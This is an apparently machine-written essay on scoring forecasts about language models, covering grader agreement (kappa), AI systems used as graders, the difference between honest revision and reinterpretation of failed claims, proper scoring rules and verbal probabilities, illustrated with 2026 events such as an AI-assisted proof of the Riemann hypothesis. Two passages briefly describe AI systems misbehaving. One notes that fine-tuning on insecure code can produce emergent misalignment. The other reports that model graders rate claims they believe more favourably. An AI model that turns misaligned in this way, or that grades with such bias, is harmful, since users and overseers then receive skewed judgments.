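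Here pₒ is the agreement they reached and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For Chloe and Dev, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers often call anything above 0.6 substantial, but this is only a convention.

At 0.35, the scorer shouldn't publish a total yet. It would be better to read the 15 disputed items and look for a common cause. If nine of them contain words like "struggle" or "reliably", the scorer can define each word and give the items to new graders, who haven't already committed to a verdict.

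Kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If Chloe and Dev each mark 48 of the 50 predictions true but pick different ones as false, they agree on 92% of the items, but kappa is slightly below zero. On Marcus's list, if a score of 0.5 or more counts as true, Habryka agrees with Marcus on three of the seven items, and kappa is 0. It would be 0 for any grader who marked at least one item false, because Marcus marked everything true and so didn't distinguish between items. The scorer should therefore publish the table of verdicts as well as kappa.

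The basic formula for kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. If graders can choose "ambiguous", the scorer may prefer a weighted version, which counts "true" against "false" as a bigger disagreement than "true" against "ambiguous". A high kappa shows only that the graders read the predictions alike. Two graders who favor the metaphor could reach 0.9 while making the same mistakes, so the most useful figure is the agreement between a grader who favors the metaphor and one who doubts it.

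### AI systems as graders

An AI system can search 474 newsletter posts for predictions, applying the same instructions to each one. Few people would volunteer for this, and those who did would get tired. An AI system can also help check a finished review. Luu asked ChatGPT and Claude to look for errors in his, and both found small ones, which he fixed. ChatGPT found everything Claude did and more, but it also flagged jokes. A year earlier, Luu had found such checks nearly useless.

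AI systems are less trustworthy when they give the verdicts. In one of Goldblatt's two gradings, Claude judged all 2,218 claims itself, without recording reasons or sources. When a commenter asked how Claude had decided that Tesla's product names may cause deaths, Goldblatt said that relevant evidence exists, such as investigations by the American road safety agency, but isn't in the dataset. He agreed that the collection was closer to a structured first draft than to a final verdict.

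In the other grading, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies. These are a poor source because a company is unlikely to confirm that its own product is unreliable. Goldblatt says the two gradings agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security holes, and disagreed about borderline ones. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Claude and ChatGPT learned from much of the same web text, so they may share mistakes that two people from opposite camps wouldn't.

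Goldblatt also acknowledges the circularity of using language models to judge claims about language models. A model might be biased in favour of language models, or towards agreeing with a famous critic whose articles were in its training data. Nobody can tell which from the verdicts alone. He argues that the overall pattern is informative even if individual verdicts are doubtful. This holds if the errors fall about equally in both directions, but if Claude tends to mark any confident statement as supported, grading more claims only repeats the error.

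A scorer who uses AI graders should require a source and a quotation for every verdict, so that a person can check it in a minute. The scorer can also run an easy test by giving the grader each prediction and its inversion in separate sessions. If the grader marks both as true, either the wording is loose enough to fit both outcomes or the grader approves any claim it is given.

People should also grade a random sample themselves, without seeing the model's answers. If they check 100 of the 2,218 verdicts and find 10 wrong, the error rate for the whole collection is probably between 5% and 17%, or roughly 110 to 380 wrong verdicts. If five of the 10 errors favour Marcus and five go against him, his overall percentage may still be about right. If all 10 favour him, the scorer should correct the total or have people grade the rest.

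## Telling honest revision from reinterpretation

Suppose an assistant seats everyone correctly in the forty-guest test, and the graders agree that Anna's prediction failed. She then says that by "autocomplete" she meant models trained only on text, and that post-training had turned this one into something else. She may be correcting a mistake, as people should after a surprise, or she may be protecting the metaphor from a result that ought to count against it. Her words would be the same in both cases, so the scorer has to compare them with what she said before the test and ask what she will predict next.

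### What people do with a surprise

Some people limit the claim to fewer systems. In a 2026 blog post, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 parrots paper, distinguished language models from "AI systems" and wrote that AI systems are not stochastic parrots. The paper's own definition supports her, since it covers only systems trained to predict strings. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) is hostile to the phrase but agrees that it originally referred to base models. So Mitchell may only be restoring the claim's original scope. But somebody who called ChatGPT a stochastic parrot in 2023 was talking about an assistant, and would be narrowing their claim if they adopted her distinction now.

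Others add a clause that makes the theory fit the surprising result. janus wrote the 2022 simulator essay about base models. When assistants turned out to keep up one helpful manner across most conversations, defenders such as Roger Dearnaley added that post-training favours helpful characters. After the emergent-misalignment result, they added that training on insecure code favours trolls. Both additions may be true, and a theory of base models does have to be extended once companies train them further. But with both in place, the theory fits either a steady assistant or an erratic one, unless somebody states beforehand how much each kind of training will change the odds of each character.

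An empirical claim can also become a definition. In November 2026, six days after the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, a researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity. His evidence was that no AI had independently posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that a question takes years to gain that much prestige among mathematicians, while AI has been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. Even a brilliant question posed by an AI last month would therefore fail the test.

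Finally, people can claim the success for their own side. Marcus did this in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, leaked. He pointed to a 3,167-line file of if-then rules with 486 branch points and called the agent "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit symbolic rules. He described it as a "massive vindication" of what he had urged for 25 years.

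Marcus had certainly urged a neurosymbolic approach, in a 2001 book among other places. But nearly every program contains if-then rules. One of his readers commented that GPT-3's developers had screened its output with simple string matching. If that is enough to make a product neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was neurosymbolic, although Marcus had used its failures to argue for a different approach. Belle and Marcus (2026) themselves describe the field as a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

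Marcus can reply that the rules in Claude Code are essential. Engineers could test this by pairing the same model with much simpler rules, then the same rules with an older model, and seeing which change hurts performance more. Until someone does, the leaked file shows only that the rules exist. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests also took a diagram of Claude Code's agents as vindication, but of the phrase "stochastic flocks", while moving away from "stochastic parrot" as a description of such systems. So two writers with quite different views each counted the same product as proof that they had been right.

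### What people had said about the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. Roughly, it implies that primes are spread about as evenly as if each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the expected number of primes up to n differs from the actual number by not much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of about 130, while √n is 1,000.

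On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The test for accepting such a proof was already on record. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions eight days earlier:

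1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it depend on a bug in Lean's core?

The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran the corresponding checks. The next day they declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

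Few people had expected this so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, collected earlier statements, and Häggström later added one of his own, from a recorded seminar:

| When | Who | Statement | How it looks after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Andrew Sutherland, mathematician | An AI that can prove it "is not one I'd want to meet" | Names a warning sign but gives no date |
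| September 2024 | Marcus | It was "misleading" of an OpenAI employee to suggest that AI might solve it | A complaint about publicity, and a miss only if he meant it wouldn't happen |
| September 2025 | Häggström | If anything happens in the near term, AI will be involved | Right |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 | 24 years too late, though he was speculating |
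| 2026 | Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | 10% chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year | The less likely outcome happened |
| November 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Central estimate of 2035 | Nine years too late |

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, but that date may overstate how surprised people were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date.

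Häggström's prediction was riskier than it looks. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says the draft has problems and is far from ready, but if he had finished a sound version a few months earlier, Häggström would have been wrong.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published before the proof, reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis. That claim described the situation at the time, so it doesn't belong in the table.

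There is less evidence that people had named the proof as a warning sign than those who cite it suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that the hypothesis was "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as the canary for dangerously advanced AI, and Sutherland's remark supports him. Williams also cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, but that story is about an AI pursuing a goal without limit and doesn't treat a proof as a sign of anything. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander but found when he looked it up that it was about a different problem, P versus NP. Yudkowsky may still be right about what people had said over three decades, but a scorer would need the quotations to check.

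### The responses to the proof

Some people concluded that the problem had been easier than everybody thought. A scorer can't rule that out from one case. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, accepted the point and answered that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might turn out to be easier than expected too. People who give this explanation risk being proved wrong only if they name a problem that they still consider hard.

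In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but warned against generalising from it. Alpöge had guided the model for months. He had also relied on Lean, which Marcus classes as symbolic AI, and on a library of over two million lines that people had built over years. Marcus compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he thinks led to little else. He added that verifiable methods had helped mathematics more than other fields, "exactly as I predicted in 2024".

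Marcus links to the 2024 post, so a scorer can check its date and wording, and he deserves credit if it is as he describes. But a prediction about which fields would benefit most would be consistent with a proof in 2026, a proof in 2050 or no proof at all. His point about human guidance is fair, since Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work. Alpöge also writes, however, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus makes the stronger claim that current AI could not have done the work alone. Somebody could test that by giving models of the same generation comparably hard problems without an expert to guide them.

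The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede question whether such a result solves the problem in *After Math* (2026), which distinguishes two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a deduction that a machine can check without understanding it. In the intelligible sense, it gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and build on. Until recently, nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a solution needs both, and that a machine-checked proof nobody understands provides only an answer.

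De Toffoli and Duede published this view on 12 September 2026, ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, so they didn't invent it to deal with the Riemann hypothesis. But they wrote the essay in response to OpenAI's announcement, four days earlier, of a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Parts of the view are older. They cite the mathematician William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding from proofs. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a lecture from the summer of 2026 in which Tao urged mathematicians to put less weight on being first to a proof and more on digesting it. De Toffoli and Duede added the stronger claim that a correct proof can leave a problem unsolved.

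Their best reply is that nobody had needed to say so before. People often discover that a word has two meanings only when a new case fits only one of them, and no one had faced a proof of this kind. They are also right about the lack of understanding. A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". And De Toffoli and Duede write openly in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians may need "a new ideal" for proofs, which people hiding a change would be unlikely to write.

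One can express the worry without redefining the word, though. In *Math 2.0*, an October talk, Tao (2026) kept its usual meaning. He said that mathematicians broadly agree on what a correct and complete proof is, and that solving problems is only a proxy for more valuable goals. On his account, AI can solve the problem without giving mathematicians what they most wanted.

De Toffoli and Duede also argue that even if AI produced an intelligible proof, it would not have "solved" mathematics, because mathematicians do much more than solve problems. This is reasonable, but it means that no proof could count against their wider position. A scorer should class the position as definitional and leave it out of the totals. Someone who forecast that AI wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis can't use this position to rescore a miss as a hit, because the forecast used "prove" in the sense that Buzzard's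 questions test.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim responsibility for the proof or even claim to understand it. Some people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to make a similar claim about accountability, and better AI can't refute either claim. The statement also says that no mathematician can confirm the proof "with full certainty". Taken literally, that is true of every long proof, including those that people write by hand.

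### How experts defend failed forecasts

People defended failed predictions in much the same ways before language models existed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events, some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts according to the bookseller Herder. For each question, the experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, holding steady or gaining. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance.

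Tetlock sorted the experts along a scale between two types, which he named after animals in an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Foxes forecast better and learned more from surprises. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to work out how much each expert should have revised their beliefs after an unexpected result, given the odds the expert had stated. Foxes made about 59% of that revision and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

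Suppose Anna is 80% confident in her autocomplete view. She gives a model a 20% chance of passing the seating test if her view is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. The model passes, so by Bayes' rule her confidence should fall to 50%. It would fall only to about 62% if she updated as much as Tetlock's average fox, and to about 74% if she updated as much as his average hedgehog.

The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock lists some of the reasons the experts gave for not changing their views: "It almost went my way", "I'll be proved right later", and that it had been the right mistake to make. Any of these can be true. For example, a forecaster who expected a coup may learn that the plotters missed their chance by an hour. But Collins notes that the experts who excused their own near misses hardly ever excused other people's. Tetlock also tried adjusting the scores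 to allow for some of the excuses, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

Experts treated themselves and their rivals differently, so a scorer can check whether an expert would accept the same excuse when it helps a rival. If Marcus discounts the Riemann proof because a person guided the AI, the scorer can ask whether he would also discount an AI's failure because a person guided it badly. If Ben excuses his own wrong forecast because it was only two years early, he should also excuse one of Anna's that was two years late.

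### Lakatos's test

Tetlock's figures show that people usually revise too little, but they don't show which revisions are sound. Astronomers were right to keep Newton's laws when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives a similar example. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun, which implies that the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries before detecting it in 1838.

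Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core of ideas that scientists keep and a protective belt of assumptions that they revise. In Copernicus's programme, the core was the idea that the earth moves, and the belt included an assumption about how far away the stars are. Similarly, "a language model only continues text" could serve as a core, with assumptions about post-training as its belt.

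Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, distinguished good changes from bad ones by looking at a series of versions of a theory instead of a single version. A new version is theoretically progressive if it keeps the unrefuted content of the old one and also predicts some new and unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if some of those new predictions come true. A series is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos called a change that only removes a contradiction a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation".

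As soon as somebody announces a revision, a scorer can check whether it makes a new prediction. Finding out whether the prediction comes true may take years, so the scorer can record the revision as pending until then. Lakatos's standard is too generous for a metaphor that users can reinterpret, because it also counts facts from the past as predictions if they were new to the theory.

Lakatos didn't object to new definitions as such. In *Proofs and Refutations*, a class discusses Euler's theorem that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal two. An ordinary cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a student produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The teacher openly asks the class to change the meaning of "proof" to a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller ones, and admits that his own proof hadn't guaranteed the theorem. The class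 can then work out which of the smaller conjectures fails for the hollow cube.

### A rule for revised versions

A revision is legitimate when its author marks the old version as failed and dates the new one, and when some result that the old version allowed would show the new one to be wrong.

Marking the failure matters because experts who have an excuse tend to move only part of the way. It also keeps the miss in the record, so that the new version doesn't inherit a clean one. The date stops the author from claiming results that were already out. The last condition is Lakatos's demand for a new prediction, and it is the easiest to get wrong. Anna might revise her view in either of two ways after the assistant's success:

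| Result | Old version: no language model can plan | Narrower version: no base model can plan | Bolder version: base models can't plan, but post-training teaches planning wherever a program can grade the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model plans well | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An assistant plans well | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if it had such training |
| An assistant with such training plans badly | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

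The narrower version allows every result the old one did plus one more, so it only repairs the old version. The bolder version adds a new risk of being wrong, because Anna now expects success where she used to expect failure. Adding more things that assistants will never do wouldn't be enough, since the old version already ruled those out.

Anna may have no new prediction. If she says, "I was wrong about assistants, and I now claim this only for base models", she is being honest, and a scorer shouldn't treat her like someone who pretends to have meant only base models all along. But she has withdrawn part of her claim, and the rest has no new support. She doesn't have to give up the metaphor. Lakatos thought people should replace a theory only when they have a better one.

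### The rule applied

Mitchell's distinction doesn't rule out anything that the 2021 paper allowed. If her claim was always about language models alone, she has no failure to mark, and the distinction is a clarification that earns no credit. Someone who had called assistants parrots would need to do more. They could write, "I was wrong about assistants. The tools and checks around the model account for the assistants' success, so on new planning problems a full system will beat the same model on its own by at least 30 percentage points." Their old view allowed the system and the model to fail equally, so a smaller gap would now count against them.

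The extended simulator theory can pass more easily, because the original essay left nearly everything about assistants open. A defender could predict that fine-tuning on the habits of one kind of character will strengthen that character's other habits more than those of characters who don't fit the examples. This prediction rules out a result only if the defender names the characters and habits before the experiment. A defender who once expected assistants to be as changeable as base models should also say that expectation was wrong. The troll explanation of emergent misalignment doesn't qualify because it came after the result, but a version dated before the next experiment would.

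People who expect fast progress can break the rule by loosening their criteria after seeing a result and claiming success too early, just as a sceptic may tighten the criteria. Alexander did this in 2022 when he accepted robots in place of people, though he withdrew the claim after the graders disagreed. After the Riemann proof, Marcus complained that many people on social media believed AI had solved the problem alone. An optimist who had predicted an unaided proof can't count this one as a success, because Alpöge gave the AI months of guidance.

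The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes closer to meeting the rule. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), written in September after the Navier–Stokes result, he recalls that 20 years earlier he and his sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. He also mocks people who respond to each new result with "no one ever denied that", though they had denied it.

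Aaronson acknowledges that his old view failed and gives a date for his new one, but he states the old criterion from memory, and a scorer would want a quotation from 2006. His new view is harder to test. He thinks the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology by AI, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", which is compatible with AI still failing at any given task. But he also writes that he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. If someone needs him to prove one in 2028 and he does, he will have been wrong, whereas his 2006 view would have allowed it.

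Revisions are harder to disguise on a prediction market. Mowshowitz quotes a report that, in the week of the Riemann proof, the market price for somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. A rise from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. It is justified only if such a proof was 19 times as likely to appear when P versus NP is about to be settled as when it isn't. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low. Both prices are on record with their dates, and the traders could raise the chance of a solution only by lowering the chance that the problem would stay open.

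## Calculating what vagueness should cost

Anna and Chloe both call language models autocomplete. An assistant is about to attempt ten new planning tasks, and graders will mark each one pass or fail. Anna commits to one reading, that the model can't plan anything far from its training text, and gives an 80% chance of failure on every task. Chloe keeps two readings open. She will explain a failure by saying that the model had no familiar pattern to copy, and a pass by saying that the web is full of planning puzzles.

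Chloe hasn't given a number, so the scorer has to infer one. Suppose one of her readings implies an 80% chance of failure and the other a 20% chance. If she won't say which she trusts more, the scorer weights them equally and uses the average, 50%. If she said beforehand that she trusted the pessimistic reading three times as much as the other, the scorer would use the weighted average, 65%.

The assistant fails eight of the ten tasks. Anna expected failure every time, so she has eight hits and two misses.

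### Two ways to grade a probability

A count of hits would be the same whether Anna had said 51% or 99%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes this point about scores that depend only on which side of a threshold a forecast falls. To reward the right degree of confidence, a scorer needs a formula that uses the stated probability.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950. The Brier score is the average, over all the forecasts, of

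(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Anna's penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each hit and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each miss, which gives an average of 0.16. Chloe's penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so a scorer should check the formula before comparing scores from different places.

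The logarithmic score is the average of −ln p, the penalty developers use in training language models. Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Anna's penalty is 0.22 for a hit and 1.61 for a miss, and her average is 0.50. Chloe's average is 0.69.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose Anna believes the chance of failure is q but states p. Her expected Brier penalty is

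q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't do anything about the last term, because it doesn't contain p. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or false modesty makes her expected penalty larger. Her expected logarithmic penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expression is again lowest at p = q.

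Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Someone who knows a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six would average 0.72 points by saying 17% but 0.80 by saying 5%. Under this rule, Anna would expect to score highest by claiming certainty about everything she thought more likely than not.

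### From scores to evidence

To find how strongly the ten results favour Anna over Chloe, the scorer multiplies the probabilities that each gave to what happened, then divides one product by the other:

(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

The results therefore favour Anna by about 6.9 to 1. The logarithmic score gives the same ratio, since Anna's total penalty is 5.00, Chloe's is 6.93, and the difference of 1.93 is the natural logarithm of 6.9. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace this connection to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence".

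| Hits out of 10 | Anna's Brier score | Chloe's Brier score | What the results favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | Anna, 110 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Anna, 27 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Anna, 6.9 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Anna, 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.25 | Chloe, 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | Chloe, 9.3 to 1 |

A bystander who started out thinking the two views equally good should give Anna's a probability of 87% after eight hits, but only 63% after seven. With six hits, Anna loses even though she was right more often than not, because she was overconfident. Chloe can't do either badly or well.

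### Choosing the reading afterwards

Suppose Chloe looks at the results before she says anything. For the eight failures, she uses the reading on which the model had nothing to copy, and for the two passes, she uses the reading on which it had something to copy. She then claims to have predicted all ten results correctly. If the scorer recorded this as ten forecasts of 100%, she would have a perfect Brier score of zero, and the likelihood ratio would be 149 to 1 in her favour over Anna.

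Chloe's two readings cover every result because they are exact opposites, but a larger set of unrelated readings covers nearly as many. People use "stochastic parrot" for at least seven claims. Suppose a metaphor has seven readings and each independently has an even chance of fitting any result. The chance that none of them fits is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128, so at least one fits 99.2% of the time. Someone free to choose a new reading after each result would have a 92% chance of explaining all ten results. Real readings overlap, which lowers these figures, but people can also invent new readings.

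The remedy is to score the metaphor on the average of its readings instead of the best one:

P(result | metaphor) = w₁ × P(result | R₁) + … + wₖ × P(result | Rₖ)

Here R₁ to Rₖ are the readings, and the weights w₁ to wₖ, which add up to 1, are how much the user trusted each reading beforehand. Statisticians average over a model's unknown settings in the same way, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. If the weights are equal and only one of the k readings allowed for the result, the metaphor gets credit for 1/k of the probability that this reading gave the result. This adds ln k to its penalty on the logarithmic score.

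Chloe's average is 50% for each result, so her ten out of ten scores the same as ten forecasts of 50%. Her total penalty is so large because she can change readings from task to task. If she had to keep one reading for all ten tasks, she would pick the pessimistic one afterwards, and the scorer would halve the probability that reading gave to the whole set of results. Anna would then lead by only 2 to 1.

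A scorer can discount a retrodiction in the same way. Suppose someone says after a surprising experiment that their metaphor had implied a 70% chance of the result. If they could have chosen among seven readings, and the other six made the result very unlikely, the scorer should credit them with about 10%. The count of seven is uncertain because nobody can list every reading a person might have used, but the scorer can at least count the readings already published before the experiment and show how the credit changes with a larger number. The discount is for the freedom to choose a reading, so it applies whether or not advance prediction matters in itself, which philosophers dispute.

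### A fixed amount of probability

Ten tasks with two possible results each can produce 1,024 different sequences, and the probabilities that a view gives them must add up to 100%. Anna's forecasts gave 10.7% to the sequence with ten failures and 0.67% to each sequence with eight. That left less for the other sequences, and her forecasts gave ten passes about one chance in ten million. If a view fits all 1,024 sequences equally well, its user can say that it allowed for whatever happened, but it gave that sequence a probability of less than 0.1%.

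Psychologists have the same problem with theories whose settings they can adjust to match data. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that a good fit is not persuasive by itself. Readers also need to know what results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely other results were beforehand. Roberts and Pashler write that the history of psychology seems to contain no theory supported mainly by good fits that led to demonstrable progress.

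Chloe's claim fails on the first of these points, because no result would have been a bad fit. Anna's eight hits satisfy it but don't settle the other two. If somebody ran the test again, the assistant might fail six tasks or nine. If the tasks were so hard that everybody expected failure, her success is weak evidence for her reading. Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a theory gains strong support only from a test it might plausibly have failed.

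### Numbers for "unlikely" and "cannot"

Most people who use metaphors for language models write that a model is "unlikely" to do something, or that it "cannot", rather than giving a probability such as 80%. To use these formulas, a scorer has to turn such words into numbers, and people interpret the words very differently.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies of 35 expressions. In one of the studies, people's figures for "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 924 people and found an average of 29% for "unlikely" in sentences from intelligence reports and 22% for the word alone. For "likely", the averages were 73% and 75%. People differed more over the negative words than the positive ones. "Possible" is even more ambiguous, because some people take it to mean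 a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

The figure for "unlikely" is not always 100% minus the figure for "likely". In the human norms that Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) used as a benchmark in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, the two figures add up to 85%. The averages from Wintle and colleagues add up to 102% or 97%, so the gap is not constant. A scorer who changes "likely to fail" to "unlikely to succeed" may therefore change the forecast by accident.

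"Cannot" sounds like 0%, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% that turns out wrong. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The nearest word in the review by Vogel and colleagues is "impossible", which averaged 7%. That average probably overstates what most people mean, since nobody can answer below zero and a few high answers pull it up. A scorer might try both 1% and 7%. If the event happens, it counts against the speaker, relative to someone who said 50%, by 50 to 1 at 1% and by about 7 to 1 at 7%.

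The choice between the two scoring rules also matters most for confident denials. Suppose Anna says that a model cannot do any of ten tasks, which the scorer reads as 1% each, while Dev gives each task a 25% chance. The model does one of them. Anna has the better Brier score, 0.10 to Dev's 0.11, but Dev has the better logarithmic score, 0.40 to 0.47. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.2%. When the dispute is about whether people are too quick to say "cannot", the logarithmic score with a floor of 1% is the better choice, because it penalises overconfidence more heavily. The scorer should choose a rule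 before seeing which forecaster each one helps.

An AI system can translate the words into probabilities, but it shouldn't know the outcome. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten language models what probability a speaker had in mind, and seven gave broadly human answers. But whether the statement was true affected the models' answers far more than people's. The models tended to give the same word a higher number when they believed the statement. So a model that knows the outcome will tend to read "likely" or "unlikely" as a higher probability if the event happened and a lower one if it didn't, which inflates the scores of forecasts made in words. A scorer can prevent this by replacing the prediction in the sentence with something the model can't check, such as whether a stranger's flight will land around six.

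The best solution is for forecasters to put numbers next to their words. When Wintle and colleagues printed the intended probability range in brackets after each expression, the overlap between readers' ranges and the intended ones rose from 32% to 66%. A link to a table of ranges helped much less, and only about half the readers opened it.

### Few results, and results that go together

With only ten results, luck could decide whether Anna scores above Chloe. If Anna's 80% is exactly right for every task, she still has a 12% chance of six hits or fewer, which would put her behind Chloe. If the tasks are coin tosses, she has a 17% chance of seven hits or more, which would put her ahead. With 50 tasks, Anna would fall behind Chloe on the logarithmic score only about 1% of the time if her 80% were right.

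These figures assume that the results are independent, and results about language models often aren't. If all ten tasks depend on one skill that the model lacks, it will fail all ten, and the formula will give Anna a lead of 110 to 1. But if the first failure made the other nine certain, all ten provide only as much evidence as one, and her lead should be 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6 to 1.

In a new test, the scorer can handle results that depend on one another by revealing them one at a time and letting both forecasters revise their probabilities before the next. Multiplying the revised probabilities is then correct, as Gneiting and Raftery show for sequential forecasts. After three failures, both Anna and Chloe would probably expect a fourth, so a fourth failure would do little to separate their scores.

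Old predictions don't allow this, so the scorer has to group those that share a cause and give each group less weight. Metaculus usually changes the weights of questions in a tournament when they are highly correlated. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent results that n related ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between them. If r is 0.5, ten results are worth about 1.8. Scaling down the logarithm of Anna's 6.9 to match leaves a lead of roughly 1.4 to 1. This is only an approximation, but it is much closer to the truth than treating ten versions of one puzzle as ten separate tests.

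### Compared with what?

Chloe's 50% forecast is easy to beat. Suppose an earlier assistant from the same company had failed 75% of similar tasks last year. Someone with no view about autocomplete could have forecast 75% every time. Their Brier score would be 0.1625, almost the same as Anna's 0.16, and the results would favour Anna over them by only 1.07 to 1, so her reading of "autocomplete" would have added practically nothing to the earlier assistant's record.

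Weather forecasters express such comparisons as a skill score. For the Brier score, it is

1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

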